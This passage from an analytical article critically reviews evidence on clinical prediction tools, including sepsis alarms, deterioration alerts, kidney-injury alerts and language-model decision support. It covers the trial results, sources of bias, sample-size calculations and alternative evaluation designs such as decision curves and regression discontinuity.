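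To explain how the alerts could have worked, Boussina and colleagues point to faster antibiotics when nurses answered an alert by choosing to notify a doctor immediately. After adjustment, the time from arrival to antibiotics was 20 hours shorter for these patients than for patients whose alerts nurses closed without answering. But it was also 19 hours shorter when nurses answered that treatment was already in progress, and 13 hours shorter (not quite statistically significant) when they answered that they suspected no infection. An alert can hardly speed up treatment by 13 hours when the nurse rejects it, so most of these differences must reflect the patients and the circumstances. Four members of this team had raised the same objection against TREWS.

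Staff training is another possible cause. The hospital began preparing nurses about six months before the alerts went live and continued to give them feedback afterwards, and the researchers suggest that greater awareness of sepsis may have helped. They knew of no other improvement projects at the time. Care became more complete at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly only at the one serving mostly poorer patients. The alert may work better there, but an unrelated change at that hospital could have produced the same result. The study also did not examine whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

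Taj and colleagues rate this study at moderate risk of bias, a better rating than they give the TREWS study. Their rating seems right for the design, but the size of the effect is less convincing, and a smaller benefit would fit the data just as well.

### Epic's sepsis model with a modelled comparison

The 2026 study of Epic's model covered 86,884 encounters between June 2023 and August 2024, when clinicians could not yet see the scores, and 14,254 between late August and late December 2024, when they could. The researchers trained models on the earlier encounters to predict what each later patient's outcome would have been without the alerts. Deaths, long stays and antibiotic use were all below the predicted levels, and the researchers concluded that the evidence supports the model's safety and effectiveness.

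The reduction in deaths is too large to be a credible effect of a sepsis alarm. A third fewer inpatients died than predicted, in a population that mostly did not have sepsis. Even if septic patients accounted for half of the expected deaths, the alarm would have had to prevent two thirds of those deaths. The reduction would amount to 61 deaths averted per 10,000 encounters, about 40 times as many as in the hypothetical hospital used to illustrate the deaths-averted formula.

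The results suggest that the later patients were healthier, or that the study selected or recorded them differently. Sepsis became less common, and doctors gave antibiotics in 43.5% of encounters, compared with a predicted 47.0%. A sepsis alarm is mainly meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner, though it might also spare some patients unnecessary antibiotics by reassuring their doctors. Encounters also fell from about 195 a day to 111, which a change in the score's visibility cannot explain. If the later data left out patients who were still in hospital on the closing date, for example, they would lack many of the long stays and some of the deaths.

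A modelled comparison can correct for such changes only as far as they are recorded. It also depends on the prediction models staying calibrated after the training period. The *C. difficile* model at Michigan kept its AUROC from one year to the next while its calibration got worse. A mortality model that overestimated risk in the same way would make even an unused tool appear to save lives. The researchers could have tested for this by training on the first part of the earlier period and predicting outcomes in the last few months before the alerts. A similar gap between predicted and actual outcomes in those months would have shown that the alerts were not the cause.

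Season may also matter, because the earlier period included a whole winter and the later one stopped in December. A good forecast would account for this, but one winter provides very little data for learning a seasonal pattern.

### An alert that summoned a response team

The mechanism is clearer in the New Jersey study. Staff called a rapid response team in 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays before the alerts and in 37.5% afterwards. The risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so recorded differences between the patients account for about a quarter of the improvement. The later patients were evidently somewhat less ill, and they may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

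An 18% fall in the odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, alongside 12 more stays with a team call. If those 12 calls produced the whole benefit, more than one in four would have saved a life. Before the alerts, only 23% of high-risk patients died, so the extra calls would have had to go to unusually sick patients and save nearly all of those who would otherwise have died. More plausibly, the alerts also led staff to make some calls earlier, or other parts of the programme contributed.

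RWJBarnabas Health says the programme included staff education and alerts within the record as well as the automatic messages, and its researchers attribute the benefit to the combination. One of them credited "the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that wants to copy the whole programme does not need to separate the effects of its parts, but the study cannot show whether the Deterioration Index was necessary. The same training and response teams might have done as well with a simple score based on vital signs.

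The hospitals were also changing their record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group planned to finish its move to Epic in October 2024, more than a year after it began testing the index. New software can change how often and how completely nurses record vital signs, and this affects who counts as high-risk because the index is calculated from those entries. If fuller records pushed more moderately ill patients over the threshold, mortality among "high-risk" patients would fall even if care stayed the same.

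Hospital mortality also depends on where patients die. Response teams often talk to very ill patients about what treatment they want, and some patients then choose to go home or to a hospice. This may be good care, but it would lower hospital mortality without prolonging anyone's life. Counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they occur, would avoid the problem.

An older programme partly supports the result. Taj and colleagues describe a study at 19 American hospitals that introduced a similar system at different times. Nurses at a central site reviewed the scores and contacted local response teams. The researchers compared hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, 15,487 of them at hospitals already using the system and 28,462 at hospitals still waiting for it. Mortality within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval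 0.78 to 0.90).

Some hospitals had started while others were still waiting, so a bad winter or a general improvement in care would have affected both groups. The outcome also included deaths after discharge. The remaining weakness is that the hospitals did not start in random order, so those with better computer systems or stronger response teams may have gone first.

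## What randomised trials have found

Random assignment would remove the confounding that weakens the studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and Epic's models, but few clinical prediction tools have been tested in a randomised trial. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) searched for trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. At least one process measure, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, improved in eight trials, but only two trials reported lower mortality.

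This count gives equal weight to trials of very different sizes. Judging by their descriptions, the two with lower mortality are a San Francisco sepsis trial with 142 patients and a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system, with about 60,000.

The San Francisco researchers randomised individual patients. A doctor who sees alerts for half of her patients may also become more watchful with the other half, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Many researchers therefore run cluster randomised trials, which randomise clinicians, wards or whole hospitals.

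### Sepsis alarms and the time to antibiotics

The San Francisco trial ran in two intensive care units from December 2016 to February 2017. The hospital's existing sepsis detector, which used fixed rules, monitored all 142 patients. For 67 of them, an algorithm from the company Dascena also calculated a risk score every hour, mainly from vital signs, and a high score triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge. Six of these 67 patients (9.0%) died in hospital, compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). Their average stay was 10.3 days, compared with 13.0 for the others.

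These results are much weaker than they appear. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and so halve the p-value. With the usual two-sided test, the p-value for length of stay, the trial's main outcome, would rise from 0.042 to about 0.08, which is not statistically significant. One more death in the algorithm's group would have made the difference in mortality non-significant too. Among patients who received antibiotics, those in the algorithm's group got them 2.8 hours earlier on average. If each hour of delay raised mortality as much as Seymour and colleagues found in New York, this would lower a mortality of 21% by about two percentage points. Chance probably accounts for most of the remaining ten points of the difference.

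*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested a sepsis alarm in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland in late 2019. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the alarm as Epic's model, which at that date means ESM v1. For 285 patients, a flag appeared in the record and the department's pharmacist received a notification. For the other 313, the system recorded the time of each alert but did not show it to anyone.

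| | With alerts | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and staff did not give more antibiotics or fluids overall. So the model that ranked patients poorly at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. According to Case Western Reserve University, Tarabichi said that recent studies had assessed the score "in isolation", which does not reflect how a hospital would use it. The pharmacist's involvement may have mattered as much as the score, because a pharmacist can get antibiotics to patients faster. But giving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner is a small change to produce 1.6 more days out of hospital, so the effect on patients is less certain than the effect on antibiotics.

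A sepsis alarm tested in Thailand was more accurate than the one in Cleveland but saved less time. Taj and colleagues describe a cluster randomised trial at one large hospital, with 256 septic patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The model had an AUROC of 0.93, well above those of simple bedside scores. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already treating most septic patients within the hour, so the alarm could do little to reduce delays. In Cleveland the median was three hours, which gave a less accurate model more delay to reduce.

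Alerts can also have little effect on care or outcomes. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a trial by Scott and colleagues in which two machine-learning models generated alerts for septic shock. With visible alerts, 39.0% of patients received early treatment, compared with 38.9% without them. Neither the time to antibiotics nor the rate of shock changed materially.

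### A simple rule on 45 wards

The largest trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, tested a rule called qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), not machine learning. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested it on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. At first, the software ran on every ward without showing alerts to staff. About every two months, the researchers turned on the alerts in another five randomly chosen wards, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

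Among the 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment, mortality was 15% lower with the alerts (relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Both results can be correct, as in a hypothetical two-ward trial where the alert prevents a fifth of deaths while mortality is rising for other reasons.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
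|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality if nobody saw alerts | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Ward A | 2% (silent) | 2.4% (visible) | 3.2% (visible) |
| Ward B | 2% (silent) | 3% (silent) | 3.2% (visible) |

Average mortality is higher with visible alerts (2.9%) than without them (2.3%) because the alerts came later, when patients were dying more often. Only a comparison within period 2 gives the correct answer. Analysts therefore have to adjust for time in a stepped-wedge trial.

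The adjustment was especially important in SCREEN because the pandemic began partway through. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, notes that 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on the other wards. Weakened immune systems were also more common among patients on wards with visible alerts. A standard adjustment assumes that time affects all wards in the same way. If the pandemic affected some wards more than others, part of the 15% could be an error in the statistical model.

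The changes in care also look too small for the reported benefit. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients on wards with visible alerts received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% on the other wards, a difference of about 330 patients. A relative risk of 0.85 implies about 165 fewer deaths, or one for every two additional patients given fluids. Doctors also ordered more lactate tests, blood cultures and antibiotics, which may have helped other patients. The weaker end of the confidence interval, about 70 fewer deaths, is easier to believe.

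Some other outcomes were worse with the alerts. After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, the odds of *C. difficile* infection 30% higher, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were more common. Antibiotics can cause *C. difficile* infection, so the alerts could plausibly have caused that increase. However, fewer patients needed vasopressors, and fewer acquired resistant bacteria. SCREEN is reasonable evidence that a very simple alert can reduce deaths, but the reduction could be much smaller than 15%.

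### Alarms for deterioration and death

The CONCERN model uses nurses' actions to predict patient deterioration. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who measures a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it every six. The nurse may also withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual. The model turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which both doctors and nurses see.

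A model that learns from clinicians' suspicions can be useless as an early warning, as ESM v1 was at Michigan. CONCERN uses nurses' suspicions by design. The worried nurse and the doctor who can change the treatment are different people, so the doctor can learn something new from the icon even if the nurse learns nothing.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the system's warning icon or not. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death averted for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the rate of death was 36% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Stays were also shorter than in units without the icon,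 and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% higher.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated it. They followed each patient only until the first serious event, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Based on the adjusted ratios, the icon led to about 100 fewer deaths as a first event and about 100 more transfers. Most patients who transfer survive, so uncounted deaths after transfer cannot plausibly explain the whole benefit, but a count of all deaths would be a better test.

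The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any such event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss dying patients' wishes earlier, more of these patients would have been excluded from the icon group, lowering its measured mortality without anyone living longer. The exclusion would not cause this bias if it covered only orders written before patients reached a trial unit.

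*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of a model that analyses electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Physicians in the intervention group received the model's report and a warning about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

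The upper end of that interval is almost 1, so the overall result alone is not strong evidence. The pattern within it is more convincing, because the reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69), whose physicians received warnings, and those patients also received more intensive care. But in the same group, 0.2% of patients died of heart disease with the warnings and 2.4% without them. No plausible change in care prevents more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, so chance must have exaggerated at least that difference.

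### An accurate alert without a benefit

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert that applied the standard definition to each patient's measured creatinine. Because it used measurements rather than predictions, the alert was unlikely to be wrong about who met the definition. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's record and offered a set of tests to order. The trial randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to have the alert shown to their doctors or hidden.

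With the alert, 21.3% of patients had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alert changed care only slightly. For example, doctors ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it. Doctors also have no proven treatment that reverses most kidney injury, so even an alert that caught every case and prompted a fast response might prevent few deaths.

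The alert may have done harm at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients (15.6%) died with the alert and 33 (8.6%) without it. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they chose to split them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results, and the changes in care they measured did not explain the deaths. With only 92 deaths, chance remains a serious possibility. Still, a small hospital would be reckless to assume that an alert is harmless because it only displays information. The research boards relied partly on that assumption when they waived patients' consent.

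According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney injury alerts reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials found less benefit and sometimes possible harm. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that mortality was no lower with alerts, although kidney injury progressed less often. The difference between the randomised and non-randomised results is a reason to be cautious about the before-and-after results for COMPOSER and Epic's models, and about the TREWS outcome study.

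### Trials of language models

Language models have now been tested in trials with real patients. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego to receive or not receive feedback from a language model. The model read patients' records and checked whether their care had met SEP-1, the American government's checklist for severe sepsis. According to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026), a human reviewer needs 63 steps to do this check, so physicians normally hear about their performance months later, if at all.

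Physicians who received feedback completed the checklist for 82.9% of their patients, compared with 70.1% in the control group, an adjusted difference of 13 percentage points (confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but with only 301 patients, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on mortality.

Most of the improvement came from one checklist item, a large dose of fluid, which was missing for 13.2% of the control group and 1.7% of the feedback group. Whether a patient passes depends partly on what the physician writes down, so some physicians may have learned to document their care better without changing it. The groups were also uneven, at 180 and 121 patients. A physician who rated the paper for McMaster University's evidence service pointed out that the participants knew their group, and that this could have affected which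 patients they saw. Three of the researchers hold shares in a digital health company that received money for the study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which tested whether a language model could improve care during visits to 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, see most patients at these clinics. As an officer filled in the record, GPT-4o checked the entries and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

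| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients |

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. As in SCREEN, the conclusion depends on the adjustment, but here even the adjusted result is uncertain.

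The model did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good. Prescribing for the conditions the researchers had chosen to monitor did not clearly change. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

In an earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare*, physicians reviewed 1,469 stored records from 16 Kenyan clinics where officers had used such a system in 2024. Its advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. But the physicians also found actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these it reached the final record. In 118 visits, the advice removed a risk present in the officer's first notes. These results suggest a far smaller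 net benefit than 99% agreement implies. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study at the same network of clinics as the trial, likewise found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

Officers also often didn't follow all of the advice. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red signals and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of these visits and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6%. A newer model might give better advice, but that alone won't help if officers keep ignoring parts of it.

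### How many patients a trial needs

A trial can miss a real benefit because it is too small. The chance that it detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If mortality is p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. In the invented hospital used to illustrate the deaths-averted formula, 40 of 400 septic patients die each year, and the alarm averts 1.44 of those deaths. Mortality therefore falls from 10% to 9.64%, and

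n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0871) / 0.0036² ≈ 107,000.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects need enormous trials.

| Mortality falls from 10% to | Septic patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 8% | 3,200 |
| 9% | 13,500 |
| 9.64% | 107,000 |

If sepsis occurs in 4% of admissions, each group needs about 2.7 million admissions to include 107,000 septic patients. A cluster randomised trial needs still more, because patients on the same ward resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar patients within a cluster are. With 50 septic patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1.49, and each group needs about 160,000 septic patients.

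Trials need fewer patients to detect larger effects. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts, among patients of whom 14% died. A trial would need about 2,450 septic patients in each group to detect a reduction of that size, before allowing for clustering. The trials in San Francisco, Cleveland and Thailand had between 142 and 598 patients in total, so they were too small to test mortality reliably, even on the optimistic assumption that alerts reduce it by that much.

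Small trials also overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose a trial enrols 5,000 septic patients in each group, and the true benefit is 0.36 percentage points, as in the invented hospital. The trial has only about a 9% chance of a significant result, because the observed difference would have to be at least 1.2 points, more than three times the true one. If many hospitals ran such trials and journals preferred the positive ones, readers would mostly see large benefits reported for a tool whose true benefit is small. The 12-point fall in mortality in San Francisco and the near-disappearance of cardiac deaths in the electrocardiogram trial may both be overestimates of this kind.

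A non-significant result therefore needs to be read alongside its confidence interval. In the Kenyan trial, the interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. This rules out a large harm but is compatible with a benefit that a health service would consider worthwhile at a cost of four cents a visit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. They decided not to extend it when later simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

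Trials of process measures need far fewer patients, and one in San Diego detected a change in checklist completion with 301. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a challenge for any trial, which is to balance outcomes that are easier to attribute to the model against those that matter more clinically, such as mortality. The kidney alert changed several process measures without helping patients overall.

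### Accuracy beside trial results

The next table lists the published accuracy of several tools and the results of their trials. The accuracy figure for qSOFA comes from the patients in the San Francisco trial, where it identified severe sepsis barely better than chance. qSOFA may do better on ordinary wards like those in SCREEN.

| Tool | Published accuracy | Patients or stays in trial | Trial result |
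|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA rule (SCREEN) | AUROC 0.52 | 60,055 | Mortality 15% lower after adjustment, unchanged before it |
| ESM v1 in Cleveland | AUROC 0.54 to 0.72 at nine other hospitals | 598 | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital |
| San Francisco algorithm | AUROC 0.88 | 142 | 9.0% died, compared with 21.3% |
| Thai sepsis alarm | AUROC 0.93 | 574 | Antibiotics four minutes sooner |
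| CONCERN | AUROC about 0.95 | 60,893 | Rate of death as first event 36% lower |
| Kidney-injury alert | Applies the definition itself | 6,030 | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Language model in Kenya | 99% of advice matched guidelines | 9,691 | No clear change in treatment failure |

The two least accurate tools both came with some benefit to patients, while the kidney alert, which was accurate almost by construction, did not help overall. The Hypotension Prediction Index, with an AUROC of 0.95 in its first study, also left kidney injury unchanged in its largest trial. CONCERN, by contrast, had both a high score and a large reported benefit. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to justify adopting a tool, or rejecting one that comes with a good response.

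There is too little data to conclude that accuracy makes no difference. Only five of these tools have an AUROC. Even if their trial results were all on one scale, the correlation between AUROC and result would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.68 to 0.96.

The results are also on different scales. Minutes to antibiotics cannot be converted into deaths without assuming a treatment effect, and the AUROCs refer to different events, patients and ways of scoring. Each trial also tested a model as part of a package. The Cleveland trial combined ESM v1 with a pharmacist, and the Saudi Arabian trial combined qSOFA with a structured response, so a better model in the same package might have helped more. Hospitals also seldom trial a machine-learning model that scored badly on past records. Most models that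 reach a trial have similar, high AUROCs, so a real relation between accuracy and benefit would be hard to see among them.

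## Evaluation designs that come closer to patient outcomes

Most hospitals can't run a trial large enough to measure a model's effect on deaths. Cheaper studies can test other steps from prediction to outcome, and some need only the hospital's existing records.

### Getting more from old records

The easiest improvement is to score only the predictions a model made before clinicians acted, as Kamran and colleagues did with ESM v1. This requires reliable timestamps for clinicians' orders, and it estimates how well the model finds patients whom staff are not yet treating. Inferring a benefit to patients from that estimate still requires assuming that staff would have responded to the earlier alert and that earlier treatment would have helped.

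Decision curve analysis also counts the cost of false alerts. It plots net benefit, the measure applied earlier to the ovarian model, over a range of thresholds:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the odds t / (1 − t) to an exchange rate. When t is 10%, as it is for the ovarian model, nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert.

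The silent deployment of ESM v2 at Mass General Brigham provides a worked case. With alerts at a score of 9 or more, the figures that Dutta and colleagues report imply about 242 correct and 1,873 false alerts per 10,000 encounters. At a t of 10%,

net benefit = 0.0242 − 0.1873 × 1/9 = 0.0034.

This is as good as finding 34 septic patients per 10,000 encounters with no false alerts. Acting on nobody scores 0, and acting on everybody scores −0.078. If t is 20%, the same alerts score −0.023. The sign changes at 11.4%, which is the model's PPV. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses this link to make the curves easier to read, since a model beats acting on nobody exactly when its PPV is higher than t. (In a full decision curve, the alert cut-off moves along with t.)

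The cut-off of 9 came from balancing sensitivity against specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to this practice because it implicitly sets the threshold t to the prevalence. The prevalence here is 2.9%, which means accepting 33 false alerts for each correct one, a ratio no clinician chose. Van Calster and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what threshold they would use. For the ovarian model, clinicians in several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

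Net benefit still assumes that acting on a correct alert helps. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) derives the formula by setting the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event to 1. Every true positive therefore counts in full, even if the patient was already on antibiotics. As Vickers and colleagues explain, the treatment effect affects net benefit only through the threshold probability t, whose odds equal the harm of acting on a false alert divided by the benefit of acting on a correct one.

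The next table keeps the Mass General Brigham alerts fixed and changes only the benefit. The other figures are invented. In this example, staff act on every alert, and unnecessary treatment raises the risk of death by 0.3 percentage points.

| Average fall in mortality after a correct alert | t | Net benefit per 10,000 encounters | Deaths per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% | +55 | 1.6 fewer |
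| 1.2 points (as above, but 60% of these patients were already on treatment) | 20% | −226 | 2.7 more |
| 0.7 points | 30% | −561 | 3.9 more |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, but whether it saves lives depends on a treatment effect that is not in the test data.

The usual comparisons also favour the model, because hospitals without a sepsis alarm still treat some septic patients. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline, recommends comparing a tool with the standard of care. On a decision curve, that would mean adding a line for the staff's own decisions or for a simple bedside score.

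### Simulating the staff

A simulation can estimate how much benefit remains when staff have limited time. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts death within 12 months. A high score would lead doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what treatment a seriously ill patient wants. The researchers simulated 5,000 days of admissions by repeatedly drawing from 178 real patients. A palliative-care nurse had assessed these patients without seeing the model's output. The researchers measured benefit as savings in health costs, which they estimated mainly from a randomised trial of palliative consultations.

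| Constraint | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of suitable patients cannot take part, for example because they decline | Just under 75% |
| Conversations take four days on average, so some patients go home first | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, 10% of patients unavailable, two days on average | 66% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |

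The model's AUROC was 0.86 throughout. The hospital also learned that following up patients after discharge, even with a 50% success rate, was more useful than adding one conversation a day on the wards. The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity, because only correctly flagged patients used up the daily places, while on a real ward false alerts take time too.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows how to calculate the net benefit that remains under such limits without simulating each day.

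Better accuracy can be valuable when capacity is fixed. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predict readmission to hospital. Staff saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the one with an AUROC of 0.85 saved much more money than the one with 0.73. However, the researchers had to assume how effective the staff's help was, and tried values such as 5% and 20%. If a simulation assumes that seeing the right patient always helps, a better ranking will almost certainly help too.

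### Silent runs and small pilots

Silent deployment takes more work because engineers have to connect the model to live data. It tests that connection and shows how many alerts staff would face. At Mass General Brigham, 21.2% of encounters reached the score of 9, or about 250 a day across nine hospitals. The run also showed that the model predicted sepsis within eight hours best in emergency departments, where its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

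A hospital can use such figures, as part of recurring local validation, to decide whether and where to switch alerts on. But Dutta and colleagues warn that good performance in a silent run does not necessarily mean clinical benefit.

In a small live pilot, researchers watch a few clinicians use the tool. They can measure the share of alerts the clinicians act on and may learn why the rest are ignored, as in the 214-patient pilot of the Hypotension Prediction Index. Developers can then fix some of the causes before paying for a large trial. However, a pilot is too small to measure an effect on deaths, and its results apply to later users only if they behave like the first ones, who are often enthusiasts.

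### Staggered introduction

Large hospital groups rarely introduce a tool everywhere at once, because they have to train staff. Researchers can therefore compare hospitals that have the tool with hospitals still waiting for it. If mortality falls from 15% to 12% in hospitals that start using an alarm, and from 15% to 13.5% over the same months in hospitals still waiting, the alarm's estimated effect is a reduction of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 percentage points. A before-and-after study of only the hospitals using the alarm would estimate a reduction of 3 percentage points.

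This design measures the combined effect on patients of the alert and the response to it. It assumes that, without the tool, mortality would have changed equally in both groups. That assumption is more plausible when the rollout order is random, as in SCREEN, than when it is not, as in the 19-hospital study of deterioration alerts.

Randomizing the order in which hospitals introduce a model adds little to the cost if they are introducing it gradually anyway. Five hospitals introduced TREWS over 13 months, but the outcome study compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with those whose alerts got a slow one. Comparing hospitals that had TREWS with those still waiting for it would have better addressed whether to install it, although five hospitals are too few for a precise answer.

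### Patients just above and below a threshold

If a clinic refers everyone with a risk score of 20% or more to a prevention programme, patients who score 20.1% get the referral and those who score 19.9% do not. The two groups are otherwise almost identical, so a jump in outcomes at 20% probably comes from the referral. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have explored the design for statin prescribing and for extra care after discharge.

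The design avoids most confounding because the score, not the doctor, determines who gets the referral. It fails if doctors can adjust a patient's score to move it past the threshold, or if something else also changes at the same score. It estimates the effect only near the threshold, so it cannot measure the effect on the sickest patients. It works better for scores that staff calculate once per visit than for sepsis alarms, because a patient just below the alarm threshold at 09:00 may be above it at 09:15.

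Ordinary versions of the design also require a fixed model and threshold, and hospitals change both. If the clinic retrains its model on earlier patients, the treatment of those patients influences later patients' scores, which breaks the usual assumption that patients are independent. To handle this, Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues calculate the score that every version of the model would have given each patient, relative to the threshold in force at the time. They then compare treated and untreated patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. Updates can even help, because they can put similar patients in both the treated and untreated groups. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets the treatment while the threshold is 10%, but not after it rises to 15%.

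They tested the method in simulations of heart-disease prevention, using characteristics of real people from an American health survey. In one simulation, the programme could take only 30% of patients, so the threshold was updated after every 100 patients and rose from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), close to the true effect of 24.7. The method did less well when the model changed. In one run with a recalibrated model, it estimated an effect of 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0, although the confidence interval included the true value. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four standard methods.

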